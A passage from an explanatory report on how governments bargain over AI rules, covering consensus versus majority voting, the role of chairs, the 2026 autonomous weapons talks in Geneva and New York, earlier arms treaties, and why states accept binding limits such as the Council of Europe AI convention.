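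Miettinen and Vanberg acknowledge that their model leaves out any harm to the states that a majority outvotes. They suggest that governments might accept an all-but-one rule more easily than an ordinary qualified majority, and cite a 2020 survey of experts which concluded that only six EU member states supported more majority voting.

### Refusal as a signal

The governments in that model know each other's limits, but in practice a delegation often has to guess whether a refusal is a bluff. In the working paper *Legislative bargaining with private information*, Piazolo and Vanberg (2024) study a proposer who faces two responders and doesn't know how much either needs.

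Suppose an agreement creates a benefit of 100. If the talks fail, each responding government keeps something worth either 10 or 40 to it, with equal probability, and only that government knows which. The proposer makes an offer. If that offer fails, the talks have a 20 per cent chance of ending, and otherwise the proposer makes one last offer. An agreement is always possible, because 100 is enough to satisfy two governments that each need 40.

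Under unanimity, a government that refuses the first offer defeats it and gets a better one next, because the proposer becomes more confident that the government needs 40. A government that needs only 10 can therefore gain by acting like one that needs 40. The proposer's best plan is to offer one government enough to be sure of its vote and risk a lower offer to the other. The lower offer fails half the time in each round, so the talks end without agreement in 30 per cent of cases.

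If the proposer needs only one of the two votes, a refusal has the opposite effect, because it signals that the government would demand more for its vote and the proposer can make the next offer to the other one. With these numbers, one of the governments accepts the first offer and the talks always succeed.

Piazolo and Vanberg found that majority voting carries a greater risk of breakdown than unanimity only within a narrow range of values and when the talks are very likely to end after one failure. They also found that proposers do better under majority voting, while responders usually prefer unanimity. A government that expects to write the first draft may therefore favour a different rule from one that expects to react to it.

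Refusals at the UN are harder to interpret than those in this model. A delegate may reject a text because their government opposes it, because a better offer might follow, or because nobody in the capital has replied, and an observer of the meeting would see the same objection in each case.

### Why bodies that can vote seek consensus

Many bodies avoid voting even when their rules allow it, although these models assume that delegates vote whenever they can. Lockwood Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, reports that the UN General Assembly adopts roughly three-quarters of its resolutions without a vote, although its rules require only a simple or two-thirds majority. The World Trade Organization can also decide by majority, with one vote per member, but almost never does. At the International Monetary Fund, the chair determines "a sense of the meeting"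 instead of holding a formal vote.

Lockwood Payton argues that states favour consensus when they expect to be outvoted. At the International Monetary Fund, votes depend on financial contributions. OECD members, most of them rich, were about 15 per cent of the membership but had 64 per cent of the votes, so poorer countries have reason to prefer consensus. In the UN General Assembly, each state has one vote and developing countries are the majority, so richer states have more to gain from consensus.

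At the Law of the Sea conference, which began in 1973, the Group of 77 wanted to decide by simple majority and had enough members to win such votes. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community wanted consensus, partly because they had the technology to mine the deep seabed and could lose control over the rules for it. They could also refuse to take part, which would have left the majority with a treaty that the main seabed powers ignored. The conference agreed to seek consensus first and to vote only after a two-thirds majority had decided that all efforts to reach consensus had failed.

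The arrangement kept these states negotiating for years but did not secure everyone's agreement. In 1982 the United States demanded a vote on the final text and lost by 130 to 4, with 17 abstentions. Adopting the text could not make the United States a party to the convention, which it has still not ratified.

Delegates who seek consensus still know what would happen in a vote, and they bargain accordingly. When a group of developing countries and middle powers blocked consensus on starting the Uruguay Round of trade talks in the 1980s, the United States, the European Community and Japan agreed to renegotiate the agenda. Lockwood Payton suggests that these three would probably have lost a vote. At the International Monetary Fund, where the largest economies hold the most votes, critics argue that decisions follow the weighted votes even though nobody counts them, and that consensus mainly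 hides who had the power.

A body can move quickly from consensus to voting. The General Assembly adopted its first AI resolution without a vote, but two years later it outvoted the United States to appoint the members of the scientific panel. Under a consensus rule, the American objection alone would have blocked the appointments.

### Agreement without opposition in the EU Council

The Council of the EU offers better data because it publishes how governments vote on legislation. Dorothee Heisenberg's "The Institution of 'Consensus' in the European Union" (2005) found that the Council adopted about four-fifths of its legislation by consensus between 1994 and 2002, even though it often needed only a qualified majority. VoteWatch Europe, a group that tracked EU votes, counted abstentions as dissent in *Agreeing to Disagree* (2012) and found that governments were unanimous in about two-thirds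 of votes after mid-2009.

Neither figure means that governments agreed from the start. The chair usually calls a vote only once a sufficient majority exists, so proposals that would fail seldom appear in the record. A government that expects to lose may also vote in favour in return for a change to the text, or to avoid telling its parliament that it was defeated. The threat of a vote can therefore shape a decision that looks unanimous.

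The EU's AI Act followed this pattern. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the large models on which many AI products are built, and proposed codes of conduct instead. The three countries have nearly half of the EU's population, but they needed a fourth government to block the law, because blocking takes at least four states with more than 35 per cent of the population. The compromise reached in December kept binding duties for these models and let developers use a code of practice to show that they comply. The ambassadors of all 27 member states endorsed it on 2 February 2024.

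If the Act had required unanimity, any one of the three could have blocked it alone. Under a qualified majority, each had to consider whether the others would settle first and whether a fourth state would join the three. The bargaining models describe this pressure, but one case is not enough to show that it changed the result, since the three governments may simply have thought the final text was good enough.

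Council votes are not regularly close, which also complicates Harstad's prediction. They would be if governments expected the keenest delegates to form a minimal majority and ignore everyone else. Governments probably seek wider support because the same 27 meet every week on many subjects, and those in the majority on one vote may need the outvoted governments on a later one. Informally, then, a proposal needs a larger majority than the law requires. By Harstad's logic, governments should therefore send delegates who are more reluctant than the legal threshold alone would suggest.

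### What the chair can do

Under any voting rule, someone has to write the text that delegates accept or reject. *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (Tallberg, 2006) argues that states give this job to a chair because they cannot easily do it themselves. When dozens of delegations make proposals, the agenda becomes unmanageable. Delegates also hide how much they would concede, so they may miss a deal that all of them would accept.

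A chair can meet each delegation privately, learn its limits and draft a single negotiating text. Delegates may tell the chair about a fallback position that they would hide from their opponents. The chair also decides the order of business, who speaks and when to break for private talks. The chair usually has a secretariat that knows the subject and the rules better than most delegations.

Tallberg expects chairs to use these advantages for themselves as well as for the group. In the earlier example of limits on AI training, both states would accept anything from 4 to 6. A chair who has learned this in confidence can circulate a text at 4.2 or at 5.8, and either would pass. The delegates may not realise that a very different text would also have been acceptable.

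The voting rule affects how much the chair can do with this information. Under unanimity, the text has to stay within every government's limits, so a single stubborn delegation can leave the chair almost no room. Under majority voting, the chair can choose which governments to satisfy. The chair still has influence under consensus, because the chair's draft is often the only text with a chance of adoption. In the autonomous weapons talks, for instance, the chair dropped a disputed paragraph on his own judgement.

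Chairs can also decide whether consensus exists. At the UN climate conference in Cancún in 2010, Bolivia objected to the final package. The conference president, Mexico's foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, replied that consensus did not give one delegation a veto and, to applause, declared the package adopted. Such a ruling depends on the other delegations' support. A chair who overruled a major power, or ten small states, would risk a walkout.

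Tallberg's article sets out a theory without testing it, though he examined negotiations in the EU and other organisations in a book published the same year. The theory suggests that governments should care about who chairs an AI body as well as its voting rule. For example, the co-chairs of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance write its summary. Nobody votes on the summary, so a delegate who wants a point included has to persuade the co-chairs. A government that gets the chair should also expect other delegations to be suspicious of its drafts.

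### The case for unanimity

Majority voting does well in the bargaining models partly because they leave out the harm that a decision does to people who opposed it. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock called this harm the *external costs* of a collective decision and distinguished it from *decision costs*, the time and effort of reaching agreement. Decision costs rise with the number of votes required, while external costs fall, reaching zero under unanimity. Miettinen and Vanberg study only decision costs.

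External costs could be large for AI. A majority of states without leading AI companies might impose expensive duties on the few that have them, or a majority of rich states might adopt safety requirements that developers in poorer countries cannot afford to meet. Without a veto to bargain with, the outvoted states would have to trust the majority to compensate them, and the majority in the three-state example had no reason to do so.

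Unanimity can also divide the gains more equally than majority voting while reaching agreement just as quickly. Miettinen and Vanberg find that it does so when three governments make moderate demands that are likely to hold. This advantage is harder to keep in a large body because the condition for immediate agreement becomes stricter with every new member.

Another argument is that a government that has accepted a rule may find it harder to justify breaking it later, and officials who helped to write the rule will understand it better. In September 2015 the Council decided by qualified majority to relocate 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against. Hungary took nobody and the Czech Republic took 12. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that both countries, along with Poland, had broken EU law.

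But Poland had voted for the decision, shortly before an election that brought opponents of the decision to power. Romania had voted against it, yet took in several hundred people. A delegate's vote was therefore not a reliable guide to whether the country would comply, and the government in power at home seems to have mattered at least as much.

High compliance with unanimous decisions can also be misleading. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in "Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" (1996) that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. If every government can veto a rule on AI testing, they may agree only on one that every country's developers already meet. To tell whether unanimity improved compliance, researchers would have to compare equally demanding rules adopted with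 and without a unanimity requirement, and such pairs are rare.

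## What happened when governments faced both consensus and majority voting on autonomous weapons?

Autonomous weapons allow a closer comparison of consensus with majority voting than any other AI question, because governments dealt with them under both rules within a month in autumn 2026. On 29 October they voted at the UN in New York, where a majority was enough, and 163 states supported negotiations on "an instrument". From 16 to 21 November they met in Geneva, where one objection could stop a decision, and dropped the word "negotiate" on the last night.

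The Geneva meeting was the five-yearly review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. The convention sets out general rules, and five protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties adopted the most recent protocol in 2003. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons wanted a sixth protocol.

### From "possible measures" to "an instrument"

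The previous review conference, in December 2021, ended without a mandate for treaty negotiations. Japan, the United States, Australia, South Korea, India, Russia and Israel opposed one, according to The Japan Times' *Japan and U.S. block advancement in U.N. talks on autonomous weapons* (2021). The parties instead told their expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", as the United Nations recorded. In November 2023 they gave the group a more specific mandate, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). Elements are passages, such as a definition of the weapons, that could later go into either a treaty or a voluntary code.

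Delegates built up the elements in a draft called the rolling text. Agreement on any paragraph was provisional. In the December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group worked on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a delegation could reopen an agreed paragraph on the final day. In 2026, Belgium warned the others against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

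In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) found in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the draft elements captured much of the substance of the group's discussions. The group adopted its report on 4 September, after the United States and Russia had pressed for deletions. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) described the result as "significantly watered down". Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter* reported that requirements for traceability, predictability and reliability were missing.

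The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 states had reached consensus (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). But 128 is the number of parties to the convention, so it includes governments that were absent and those that disliked the text but did not object. A better measure of support for a treaty is the number of states that said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the elements. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 by August, including 66 parties to the convention, about half its membership.

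### The dispute over the agenda

Governments came to the review conference with competing plans. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). On 23 October, Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, circulated a slower version, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). The United States wanted five years to develop a non-binding instrument.

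Russia first raised a different subject, the EU's use of its speaking time as an observer to condemn the war in Ukraine. The week before the conference, Russia had demanded that observers speak only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner", and that their segment stop if any party complained. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Løvold reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) that the United States and Britain also criticised the conditions. Two annual meetings on existing protocols ended without adopting their agendas.

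On 16 November Russia blocked the review conference's agenda on the same grounds, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reported that no other state backed the demand. Many international bodies would have settled the matter with a procedural vote, but the CCW has no procedure for one. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, moved the discussion into closed informal meetings.

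This was an established tactic. Russia had forced the parties' 2024 annual meeting into informal mode by objecting to observers (Varella, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, 2024). The shortened 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group. In 2026 the dispute also prevented the conference from reviewing how states were applying the convention's existing rules. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted this at a time of rising civilian casualties.

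### How the mandate changed

Because the bargaining took place in private, the most detailed account of the drafts is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) by Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. It describes the wording shown on the meeting room's screen. Reuters saw one of the later drafts, and news agencies confirmed the outcome, but some details about who objected to which word are second-hand.

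| Proposal or draft | What the group would do | What it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Seven states, October | Negotiate | A protocol, in 2027 |
| Schialer, 23 October | Negotiate | A draft protocol, by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
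| Friday night | Negotiate | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, adopted text | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument", by 2028 |

Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2 a.m. draft, and both were gone by 3.30. Under the final mandate, the expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Governments will decide the legal status by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a protocol.

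According to delegates whom Løvold heard in the corridors, the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. Schialer's proposal had been available for four weeks, and Moscow could have sent new instructions during the conference. If he did lack such instructions, the Russian government probably chose not to send them rather than overlooked the need.

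The change of verb may matter less than the struggle over it suggests. Russia had accepted "elaborate" in the 2021 mandate, so its delegation could point to a precedent. The word also does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the committee produced a binding convention. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons lost more when they gave up "protocol", which would have specified the form of the result, and "prohibitions and restrictions", which would have described its content.

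The United States also compromised, accepting two years when it had asked for five and a mandate that leaves open the binding protocol it opposed. Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others would see the glass as half empty, according to Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The wording of the mandates has moved from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and now to "an instrument". The parties have taken five years to agree to write a text, and they have not yet chosen its legal status.

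### The votes in New York

The General Assembly considers autonomous weapons in two stages. Its First Committee, which includes all UN members, votes on disarmament resolutions in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes again in December. The figures in the table are votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
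| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Governments' views and a report by the Secretary-General |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Completion of the elements, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | Usually votes in December | CCW negotiations on "an instrument" |

Small changes in these totals may only reflect who was in the room. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reports that Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada brought the total from 161 to 166 between the two votes in 2024. The change in what states voted for is more significant. The 2024 resolution opened the discussion to countries outside the CCW for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Stop Killer Robots' *156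 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that a year later, states wanted the expert group to finish its elements with a view to future negotiations. The full Assembly voted 164 to 6 for that text, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

The request became more demanding each year, yet support hardly fell, partly because the wording stayed vague. In October 2026 states called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", without specifying that it should be binding. The ICRC cited the 163 votes when it urged governments to negotiate, and some headlines reported that 163 states wanted a ban. But three weeks later, a Reuters report on the Geneva talks, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026), put support for legally binding rules at about 100 states. Dozens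 of governments may therefore have voted for negotiations without being committed to a treaty.

None of the General Assembly resolutions obliges any state to limit its weapons, because resolutions on such subjects are recommendations. The Geneva mandate does not oblige states to do so either. It commits the parties to a process, and any protocol they adopt will bind only the states that accept it. After three years of votes and negotiations, no government has a new legal duty on autonomous weapons through either majority voting or consensus.

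### Did governments act differently when they could block?

The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against the New York resolution in October, but it passed. In November the United States and Russia joined the consensus in Geneva, but only after the other delegations had rewritten the mandate to suit them. The final report does not show that either had objected.

Supporters of a treaty also changed their behaviour, accepting weaker wording in Geneva than they had just won in New York because the alternative might have been no mandate. Brazil was among the seven states that proposed negotiating a protocol within a year, but by Friday its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, was telling reporters that delegates "cannot leave the table with empty hands".

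China has avoided choosing a side under both consensus and majority voting. In 2021 its representative was open to binding measures once states had agreed on definitions, and in October 2026 China abstained. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations described its position to AFP as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Consensus makes this easier, because as long as Russia and the United States block a treaty, China need not reveal whether it would block one too.

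Other apparent contrasts are weaker because the governments were considering different questions. Japan, Australia, South Korea and the United States opposed treaty negotiations in Geneva in 2021, but none of them voted against the New York resolution or abstained in 2023, according to the United Nations record. That resolution asked for a report, which a government could support while still opposing a treaty.

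The American vote also changed while the voting rule stayed the same. The United States supported the resolutions in 2023 and 2024, under President Biden, and opposed those in 2025 and 2026, under President Trump. The resolutions' requests had become stronger by then, but most other governments kept voting in favour. The new government seems to explain the American change better than anything about the General Assembly.

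The two forums also have different members. At least 35 of the 163 votes came from states that are not parties to the CCW and so had no say in the Geneva decision. North Korea, which voted against, is not a party either. Governments also knew in October that the resolution only referred the question to Geneva, where any party could block a decision. Voting yes therefore had few consequences, and a sceptical government could support the resolution and rely on Russia to object later.

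The same states have not decided on the same text, with the same legal consequences, under both consensus and majority voting, so their decisions do not isolate the effect of the rule. The parties would still probably have approved negotiations in Geneva if they had been able to vote. Two-thirds of the 128 parties is 86, which is below Reuters' figure of about 100, though that figure may include states outside the convention. It is much less certain how many would have voted yes knowing that the result was final, and whether the United States and Russia would then have taken part.

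### Two readings of the result

Campaigners conclude that consensus lets one state control what all the others can do. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Verity Coyle blamed years of stalemate on states "weaponizing" the rule. Løvold quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW "has gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement". Austria had warned the expert group that a poor definition, adopted only to reach agreement, could damage the subject for decades. The American delegate replied that the group could achieve both quality and consensus, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

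Defenders of the consensus rule answer that a treaty without the main military powers would change little. Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) reports that, after the 2021 conference, diplomats saw little use in dozens of countries banning weapons that none of them produced. Germany still seems to give this argument some weight. Head Topics reports that the German foreign ministry told the technology site heise online it was ready to negotiate a binding CCW protocol that could command consensus, but would not rule out supporting a different mandate.

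Earlier arms treaties offer some evidence on both claims, because supporters have twice avoided a consensus rule that was blocking them.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty requires governments to assess whether the weapons they export could be used for serious abuses. The United States agreed in 2009 to negotiate it on condition that the conference worked by consensus. The first conference failed in July 2012, when the United States, followed by Russia and others, asked for more time. At the second, on 28 March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the finished text. Mexico suggested adopting it anyway, since the UN had no agreed definition of consensus, but Russia objected.

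Supporters then took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The three opponents were the states that had blocked it five days earlier. The treaty entered into force in December 2014 and now has more than 110 parties.

The case supports the campaigners' view that a vote can save a treaty that a few states block. But the United States, the largest arms exporter, voted for this treaty, and negotiators had already softened the text to satisfy it. The vote only had to overcome the few objections that remained. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons would have to outvote the United States and Russia, and they have no finished treaty text to put to a vote.

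Adopting the Arms Trade Treaty also did not get the largest exporters to join. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the United States supplied 43 per cent of major arms exports in 2020–24. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Trump renounced the signature in 2019. Russia abstained and has not joined. China also abstained in 2013 but joined in 2020, so a government that does not support a treaty at first may still accept it later.

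### The cluster munitions treaty

Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. In November 2006 the CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate a treaty on them. Norway invited willing states to Oslo three months later, and 107 governments adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. The conference's rules allowed a two-thirds vote, but the delegates did not need one because the governments most opposed to a ban had stayed away.

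Britain came to Dublin hoping to keep some of its cluster munitions. During the conference, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that it would give up all of them, which removed a major obstacle. Because he had changed the policy, his delegates did not have to defy their instructions. The Russian delegation in Geneva in 2026 revealed no such change in Moscow's policy.

The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine did not join the ban on cluster munitions. Russia and Ukraine have used them since 2022, and the United States sent some to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025, citing the threat from Russia. These events support the diplomats who expect little from a treaty without the main military powers.

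Yet the treaty did reduce its members' arsenals. By the end of 2023 they had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, about 1.5 million cluster munitions containing 179 million smaller bombs, according to the Cluster Munition Monitor. The countries that destroyed stocks included Britain, France and Germany. Some of these governments might have scrapped ageing stocks anyway, but probably not all of them, and not by a common deadline.

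The main powers then tried to use the CCW for a weaker agreement. In 2011 the United States, with support from Russia, China and India among others, backed a protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions. About 50 states refused, mostly because they feared it would legitimize newer types. Consensus gave these supporters of a strong rule the same power to block as its opponents, whereas they could have lost a majority vote.

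These precedents suggest that a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW would depend on the middle group of producers. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which states adopted in 2017 by 122 votes to 1, has no nuclear-armed members and has not removed any warheads. The cluster munitions ban achieved more because countries that owned the weapons joined. Autonomous weapons would be harder to count and destroy, since a software update could restore a function that a government had promised to disable.

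Løvold reported that the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, Grete Herlofson, had urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" before the conference began. Norway could host one, as it did for cluster munitions. But Germany still prefers a mandate that everyone can accept, which makes it less certain that the producers whose membership mattered most in 2008 would take part.

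## When do governments let their delegates accept binding limits on AI?

Governments have finished one binding treaty specifically on AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention. As of 23 October 2026, too few had ratified it for it to take effect. Political scientists have proposed several reasons why a government might allow or forbid its delegate to accept a legal duty. Nearly all of these reasons come from studies of trade, human rights and arms control.

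### The cost to sovereignty

In "Hard and Soft Law in International Governance" (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal compared agreements by how legally binding they are, how precise they are, and how much authority they give a third party, such as a court, to interpret them. A treaty that requires governments to report AI-related deaths within ten days and lets a tribunal settle disputes is hard on all three measures. One that requires "appropriate measures" and has no tribunal is binding but otherwise soft.

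A hard agreement makes a promise more credible because a government that breaks it faces worse consequences. But it also carries what Abbott and Snidal called *sovereignty costs*. These range from an unwelcome outcome in one dispute to losing authority over a whole field or having outsiders come between a government and its citizens. Abbott and Snidal expected governments to choose softer agreements when these costs are high, or when governments cannot foresee what a rule will require. Both conditions apply to AI, because police forces, courts and welfare offices use it on citizens, and an official who approves a precise duty in 2026 cannot know which systems it will cover in 2030.

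Governments give up less by accepting binding limits if they can later suspend them or withdraw. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in "The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions" (2001) that an escape clause, which lets a government temporarily suspend a duty, makes agreement easier when pressure at home is hard to predict. Governments must face some penalty for using the clause, or they would use it whenever a rule became inconvenient. The AI convention lets a party leave altogether with little more than three months' notice, which makes the treaty safer to accept but each party's promise less valuable to the others.

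### Rivals who might cheat

Limits on military or very powerful AI give each government a reason to cheat while the others comply, so each will want to know whether the others are cheating. Inspections can help, but Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020) that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit. If no level of inspection satisfies both sides, they make no deal.

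In "Dual Use Deception" (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe added that technology is hardest to control when outsiders cannot easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones and when it has spread through the civilian economy. AI has both problems. The same chips can train a medical model or a targeting system, and an inspector who looked closely enough to tell the difference might also learn a company's methods. Governments are therefore likely to let delegates accept duties that outsiders can observe, such as publishing test results, well before they let them accept limits on training.

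Human rights duties depend less on what rivals do. If Norway lets people challenge an AI system's decision about their benefits, Norwegians gain even if Japan does nothing similar, so Norway can make the promise without inspecting other countries. But for the same reason, other governments have little to gain from punishing Norway if it breaks the promise.

### Leaders and laggards

A state that leads in AI has more to lose from limits on development, and its rivals may suspect that any rule it proposes would preserve its lead. A state that is behind might welcome limits that slow the leader, or reject them for fear that it would never catch up. China had that fear about the nuclear test ban that Johnston studied. A state's rank therefore predicts its position only if one also knows which activity the rule would restrict.

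Rivalry can also discourage governments from cooperating in general. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, argues that export controls and technological blockades make countries less able and less willing to take part in AI governance. China is the main target of American chip controls, so it has an interest in this argument.

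Most states have no leading AI developer, so they would give up little by accepting limits on the most advanced models, but they might struggle to carry out other duties. Okolo and Raji report criticism that rules modelled on the EU's suit poorer countries badly, partly because their regulators have less capacity to enforce them. A ministry in such a country could support a treaty's aims and still tell its delegate to refuse a duty to test every system the state buys.

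### Companies, legislators and future governments

Companies can lobby against binding limits at the ministries that clear a delegate's instructions, while legislators and voters may push for them. The European Parliament has called for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies with global security implications. The vote was 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The resolution cannot compel the Commission to negotiate, but the EU usually needs the Parliament's consent to conclude such a treaty.

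A government may also want a binding treaty because it distrusts its successors. Andrew Moravcsik's "The Origins of Human Rights Regimes" (2000) examined the talks that produced the European Convention on Human Rights in 1950. New or restored democracies, such as Italy and France, were the most willing to accept a court with compulsory powers and a right for individuals to complain to it. Moravcsik argued that their leaders feared a return to authoritarian rule and wanted outside judges to make it harder. Britain and the Scandinavian countries resisted both provisions, which suggests that powerful democracies did not impose the treaty on weaker ones. As established democracies, they gained less from the protection and still had to give up some control.

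A government that restricts police use of facial recognition could have the same motive if it expects its successor to lift the restriction. Signing a treaty would do little to bind the successor, so the government would have to ratify it before leaving office and preferably write the treaty's obligations into national law.

### Would governments have done it anyway?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that states often comply with treaties because the treaties ask little of them. If they are right, a binding limit on AI might change very little. They defined the *depth* of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it, and argued that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because they give states more reason to cheat. They were responding to scholars who had concluded from high compliance that enforcement matters little.

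Suppose two states agree on a mild limit on AI training. Each gains 3 if both comply, but a state that cheats while the other complies gains 5, so any penalty above 2 removes the temptation. A strict limit would be worth 4 to each, but a state that cheated would gain 9, so the penalty would have to exceed 5. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalties would have to exceed 4 and 10. States that could then impose a penalty of only 6 would sign and obey the mild limit, and would appear to be cooperating well.

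One reply is that treaties sometimes constrain even the states that chose to join them. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted the International Monetary Fund's rule against restricting certain foreign payments tended to follow it. Jana von Stein objected in "Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?" (2005) that the governments that signed were already the most likely to comply. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared signatories with similar governments that had not signed, and still found an effect. Their method could account only for differences they had measured, so a government's private intention to liberalise could still explain part of the result.

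A shallow treaty can also be strengthened later. The 1985 Vienna Convention committed states to cooperate on the ozone layer but set no limits on chemicals. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying gases, and in 1990 its parties agreed to phase those gases out. But the parties had increasingly clear evidence of damage, and companies were developing substitutes. An AI treaty without similar pressure could stay shallow.

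Moravcsik's argument suggests another reply. A treaty that requires only what today's government already does could still stop a later government from doing less.

### The Council of Europe convention: who negotiated?

The Council of Europe's AI convention was always meant to be binding, so negotiators argued about what it would cover. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, began the preparatory work in 2019. The convention applies existing human rights, democratic principles and the rule of law to AI. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get information about it, challenge its decisions and complain to an authority. Governments must also assess risks and decide whether any uses need a ban.

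According to the Council of Europe, all 46 members took part in the drafting. So did the EU, the five observer states (Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See and the United States) and six other non-members, including Israel, Australia and Uruguay. Only the members could vote. The organisation has not published governments' positions, so the most detailed account comes from interviews. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) found that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks, although neither could vote.

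The Commission spoke for all 27 EU member states, which made up well over half of the voting members. It needed a mandate from the Council of the EU to do so, which it received in November 2022. Commission officials slowed the talks until then because the EU was still writing its own AI Act and did not want a treaty that contradicted it. The delay annoyed other delegations. Serious negotiations began in spring 2023, and the Commission then relied on the EU's duty of sincere cooperation to keep member states from taking separate positions.

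This arrangement replaced 27 potential delegates, each with separate instructions, with one instructed jointly by the 27 governments. It gave the EU more weight but left the Commission little freedom on subjects where the governments had already agreed on a position. According to Hoxtell, the Commission used the AI Act as its guide throughout. Its officials knew that EU states could meet the treaty's duties by applying the Act, so they could accept softer wording without weakening any rule within the EU.

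American delegates had a different constraint because Congress had not passed a general law on AI, and President Biden could direct federal agencies but had little authority over private companies. The delegates therefore sought broad principles for governments' own use of AI. Duties for companies lay outside what Putnam calls the win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home. The other delegations could see that these domestic limits ruled such duties out.

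Governments excluded civil society and business from the group that drafted the treaty. They said this would speed up the work and stop leaks. 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry took part in the wider process, but they had little time to comment on drafts. Civil society groups still helped secure the duty to carry out impact assessments. Companies attended less after July 2023, once it was clear that the treaty would not regulate them directly.

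### Private companies and national security

The first published draft of the convention covered AI activities by both public and private bodies, and gave people affected by AI a list of specific rights. Neither provision appears in the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023). The chair and secretariat prepared that version from provisionally agreed passages and the chair's own proposals, so it does not show which governments had asked for the deletions.

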